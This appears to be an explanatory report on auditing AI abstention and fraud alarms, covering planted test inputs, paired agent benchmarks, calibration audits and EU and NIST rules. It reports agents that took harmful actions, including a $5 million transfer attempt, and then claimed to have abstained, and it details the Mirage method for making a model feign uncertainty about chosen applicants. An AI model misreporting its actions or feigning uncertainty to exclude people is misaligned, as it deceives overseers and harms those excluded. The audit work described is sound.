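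Labels for training a model to raise alarms are also worse than those for training it to abstain. When the model abstains, a clerk decides the case, which supplies the right answer for the next round of training. But if it misses a fraud, the records list the invoice as valid until someone discovers the theft, and training on those records teaches the model to ignore similar frauds. Developers can add artificial forgeries, but the model may just learn the quirks of the program that made them.

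An alarm also has to include a clear message. In 17.8% of the runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents should have abstained, they took no harmful action but also gave no clear refusal or question, so the user had nothing to act on. In another 2.6%, an agent took the harmful action and then claimed to have abstained. Developers who reward alarms would therefore have to check whether the model's report matches what it did and whether the report reached someone who could act. For thefts too rare for a model to learn from, a tripwire needs no training because a person writes the condition that triggers it.

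## Auditing abstention and alarms

When a type of theft is too rare to train a model on, it is also too rare to test whether an alarm for it works. The invoice company's fraud detector normally raises about 1,000 alarms a day, so an hour of silence means something has broken. But a bank-account tripwire that fires at random, once a year on average, has a 78% chance of staying silent for three months even if it works perfectly, so the company learns almost nothing from three months of silence.

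Abstentions are easier to count but not much easier to judge, because a model that abstains on 2% of invoices may or may not be abstaining on the ones it would get wrong.

### Planted test inputs

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their record on real bags can't show how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away that the threat was artificial, and the software records hits and misses.

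Chemical plants have a similar problem with safety valves. A valve that shuts off the gas when pressure gets too high may stand unused for years, and it can jam without any outward sign. Technicians therefore run proof tests, in which they simulate the dangerous condition and check that the valve closes. If hidden faults occur λ times a year and technicians test every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so

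share of time without protection ≈ λ × T / 2

With one hidden fault every ten years, a yearly test leaves the plant unprotected 5% of the time and a monthly test 0.4%.

The invoice company can combine the two methods by planting realistic forgeries among the day's invoices and following each one from the scan to the alarm, the clerk's inbox and the hold on the payment. The forgeries should use bank accounts that the company controls, so that it loses no money if it pays one. The engineers who maintain the detector shouldn't know which invoices are planted, since they could otherwise adjust it to catch those and little else. Planted forgeries have known right answers, as canary items do, but the company uses them to measure misses rather than cheating.

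### How many inputs to plant

If a detector misses a share m of forgeries, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is

(1 − m)^n

A detector that misses 1% of forgeries has just under a 5% chance of catching all 299 planted ones. So if the company's detector catches all 299, the company can be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1% of forgeries like these. The same confidence in a miss rate below 10% requires only 29 planted forgeries, while a miss rate below 0.1% requires 2,995.

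| Planted forgeries missed | Number needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The company has to fix the number of planted forgeries and the permitted misses in advance. If it keeps planting forgeries until the total looks good, the 95% figure no longer holds.

The calculation also assumes that the forgeries are independent draws from the kind the company cares about. If one program made all 299 from the same template, the company has tested one trick 299 times. It could instead plant 23 forgeries of each of 13 kinds, but catching all 23 of one kind only supports a miss rate below about 12% for that kind. Planted forgeries also can't test for tricks that nobody at the company has thought of.

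Planting 299 forgeries at ten a day takes a month. If the company retrains the model halfway through, the earlier results apply to a model it no longer uses.

### Testing in pairs

A detector that raises an alarm on every invoice would catch all 299 forgeries, so the auditor also needs valid invoices, preferably ones that closely match the forgeries. For example, the auditor could submit a valid invoice and a copy with one digit of the bank account number changed. The model passes only if it pays the original and stops the copy.

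AgentAbstain, the July 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues, applies this method to AI agents. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change to the request, the tools or the data that should make the agent stop. An agent gets a pair right only if it acts on the sound task and stops on the other, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability p on every task could expect to get p × (1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%, when p is one half.

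Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, completed the sound task and stopped on the flawed one in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the sound tasks (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude stopped on more of the flawed ones (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). A company with an easy fallback for the tasks a model stops on might prefer Claude's pattern.

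Models averaged 67% on pairs in which the flaw was a missing tool, compared with 28% on pairs in which two sources of evidence disagreed. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence. Agents were no more careful when a mistake would have real effects. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as sending money, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

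Liu and colleagues caught 98 of the 115 runs in which an agent acted and then claimed to have abstained. They checked the log of the agent's actions and also had a language model judge its final message. An auditor who read only the messages would have counted those runs as successes. For the invoice company, this means checking the bank's records to confirm that a payment the model reports as held did not go out.

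These were general agents, not specialized models, and the newest was GPT-5.5. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested later models in October on 60 similar pairs. GPT-6 Astra got both halves right on 70.0% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 on 38.3%. The new benchmark seems harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in both tests, scored just 35.0% on it. With 60 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

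Luo and colleagues also improved the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control software around the model. Their software repeatedly found the agent's failures, revised the harness and created new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. The final harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 80.0% and Claude Opus 5's to 61.7%, although they developed it with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model.

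Simply telling GPT-5.6 Luna to abstain when appropriate worked less well. It stopped on more of the flawed tasks (68.3%, up from 61.7%) but completed fewer of the sound ones (63.3%, down from 68.3%), and its paired score fell from 48.3% to 46.7%. A test with only flawed tasks would have shown an improvement.

### False uncertainty about chosen people

An operator can also make a model abstain dishonestly. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could reject them, but a regulator might notice the rejections. If the lender's model is "uncertain" about them instead, the lender can send them to a review so slow that many give up. Rabanser and colleagues built such models with a method they call Mirage:

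1. Train an ordinary model and calibrate it.
2. Choose the people to put at a disadvantage. In a test on loan data, these were applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan.
3. Train the model further. For everyone else, use the ordinary loss. For the chosen group, train the model toward nearly equal probabilities that still favor the right answer.
4. Set the abstention threshold just above the confidence that this produces.

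With C possible answers, the target probability in step 3 is ε + (1 − ε)/C for the right answer and (1 − ε)/C for each other answer. The loan model had two answers and an ε of 0.2, so the targets were 0.6 and 0.4. The model still picks the right answer but withholds it at any threshold above 0.6.

An accuracy check does not reveal the attack, because the loan model was right on 93.6% of the chosen group before the attack and 93.7% after it. A calibration check can reveal it, because the model's stated confidence for this group is about 0.6, far below its actual accuracy.

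The table gives results for four of the datasets. The average calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over all cases after sorting them into bands by confidence.

| Task and chosen group | Average calibration error, before and after | Error in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment; the young applicants above | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 seconds |
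| Income; married people in professional jobs | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph; white men | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 seconds |
| Objects in pictures; willow trees | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | Up to 333 seconds |

The average calibration error can hide an attack on a small group. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. At a tolerance of 0.03, the loan and income models would pass after the attack, while the two image models would fail even before it. The error in the targeted band is much easier to see, and their protocol checks each band separately. The auditor also needs to know how large the errors normally are for the task.

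The proof times in the table come from the other half of the method, Confidential Guardian. An operator may not want to show its model to an auditor, and the auditor can't trust figures that the operator calculates in private. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

1. The operator makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which prevents it from switching models during the audit but reveals nothing about the model.
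2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known right answers.
3. The operator runs the model on each case and proves that the results came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the results into bands and compares the error in each one with the agreed tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

On a laptop, auditing the loan model with 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour, and auditing the age-estimation model with 4,741 cases would take 18 days. The audit covers only the model the operator committed to, so the operator could still use a different one on its customers. To rule this out, the operator would have to prove that its decisions about real customers came from the committed model.

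The method depends most on the reference cases. The young loan applicants made up about 194 of the 9,000 cases (2.2%), so a set of 1,000 would contain only about 22, and a set without them would show almost nothing. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable on every dataset as they removed the chosen group from the reference cases. Letting the operator supply the cases is cheaper, but a dishonest operator could leave out the people it mistreats. The right answers can also be hard to get, since nobody knows whether an applicant who never received a loan would have repaid it.

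A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. An operator can also make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less. With an ε of 0.8, the error in the loan model's targeted band was only 0.042. But the chosen group's confidence then overlapped heavily with everyone else's, so a threshold that excluded the group would also exclude many other applicants. If the operator instead makes the model less accurate for the group, confidence may fall along with accuracy, but checking accuracy by group will reveal the drop in accuracy. The auditor should therefore check both calibration and each group's accuracy.

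### Monitoring without reviewing every case

An operator could also withhold answers with a simple rule outside the model, which a calibration check would not detect. To find such a rule, auditors need a log of the whole pipeline that operators can't edit. For each invoice, the log should include the time, the supplier, the model version, the confidence score, the threshold, the response and what happened to the invoice afterwards.

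Software can then track abstention rates for each supplier and over time. Suppose 2,000 suppliers each send 50 invoices a day and the model withholds 2%, an average of one per supplier. If the software warns someone whenever the model withholds six or more invoices from one supplier in a day, chance alone will produce about one false warning a day. A limit of eight reduces that to one every two or three months. A slower rise, from 2% to 6%, is easier to see in the weekly totals, where a supplier's count goes from about 7 to 21. If hundreds of suppliers reach the limit on the same day, the cause is probably a scanner or a new model version.

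A falling abstention rate is also worth checking. If the model withholds only 0.2% of invoices after retraining, it may have become better at reading them, or it may just report higher confidence.

Later outcomes help tell these apart, but they are incomplete. A supplier whose valid bill went unpaid will usually complain within weeks. A supplier that received money by mistake may say nothing, so complaints make overpayments look rarer than they are. When the company confirms an error, it can look up the model's confidence in the log. If most errors had a confidence of 0.99, no reasonable threshold would have stopped them.

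Random samples don't have this bias. Suppose clerks check a random 100 of the roughly 98,000 invoices the model answers each day, at a cost of 1,000 dollars. If they find 15 errors in the 3,000 invoices they check over 30 days, the error rate is about 0.5%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.3% to 0.8%.

The company can test the abstentions too, by having the model record the answer it would have given on each withheld invoice. When clerks decide these cases anyway, comparing their decisions with the model's answers takes little extra work. If the withheld answers are right 97% of the time, the model is abstaining too often for a threshold of 0.95. If nobody reviews the withheld invoices, the pipeline can act on the model's answer for a random few where a mistake would cost little, such as bills under 100 dollars, and wait for the outcome, though the result may not apply to larger bills.

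Random sampling doesn't work when fraud is rare. If 10 of 100,000 invoices are fraudulent, the clerks' 3,000 checks will include an average of 0.3 fraudulent invoices, so the company still needs planted forgeries to find out how many its detector misses.

### A reliability test before deployment

Before a company puts a model into service, it also needs a rule for deciding whether the model and its reviewers are reliable enough together. Chatrath and colleagues propose one in READY, their September 2026 framework. They calculate reliability as

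share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

In a test on medical audits, researchers split 750 cases into two halves. They used one half to choose the confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the agent's result, then froze the threshold and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval was at least 76%, the target. If it failed, no one was allowed to adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

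Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. The table shows four of them.

| System | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Qualified |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Qualified |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Qualified, but clinicians would review everything |

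GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimated reliability was above the target, but 375 cases weren't enough to rule out a true reliability below 76%. Gemini's stated confidence took only five values, so no threshold was usable except one that sent every case to review.

Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to exceed the target by 5 percentage points on the first half, because a threshold that only just reaches the target there often does so partly by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

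The reviewers' 90% success rate was assumed rather than measured, which is why Gemini's reliability is exactly 90.0% and why no system could have met a higher target. The minimum reviewer success rate needed to qualify was only 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so slightly worse reviewers would have disqualified Luna. A company should measure its own reviewers' success rate, preferably on a busy day.

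A company has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the tools or the kind of cases. If only the target or the cost of review changes, it can recalculate from the old records. The test measures average reliability on ordinary cases, so a system could qualify and still miss every forgery.

### What laws and standards require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act, all covering "high-risk" systems, bear directly on these checks. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make the model err. It lists backup and fail-safe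 plans as a way to achieve robustness.

None of the three requires the model itself to abstain or raise an alarm. Article 14 lets the company that uses a system carry out some of the oversight measures. A model that never abstains or raises an alarm could therefore probably comply if it ran inside a good monitor that kept logs, and if someone could stop the pipeline.

These obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, amended the Act. National Law Review explains that the amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes AI for credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure. A model that scores people's loan applications is covered, but one that checks suppliers' invoices probably isn't. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the obligations apply from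 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. Providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to keep monitoring them after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment replaced a planned mandatory template for the monitoring plan with guidance, which the European Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. In its plan, a provider could commit to testing the system with planted inputs and measuring abstention rates by group.

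The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to asking for abstention. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes a principle called "knowledge limits", which says that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. In the report's example, a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when the bird is blurry.

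The principle is a proposal, not a legal requirement. It applies to systems that are meant to be explainable, and Phillips and colleagues write that their principles don't cover how a system is used in deployment. They also warn that describing a system's limits can reveal how it works, which could help an attacker. An auditor can still adapt the two bird examples to test the invoice model by adding job applications and faint scans to its inputs. The model should withhold an answer on both and give a different reason for each, because a supplier can fix only the faint scan by sending a better copy.
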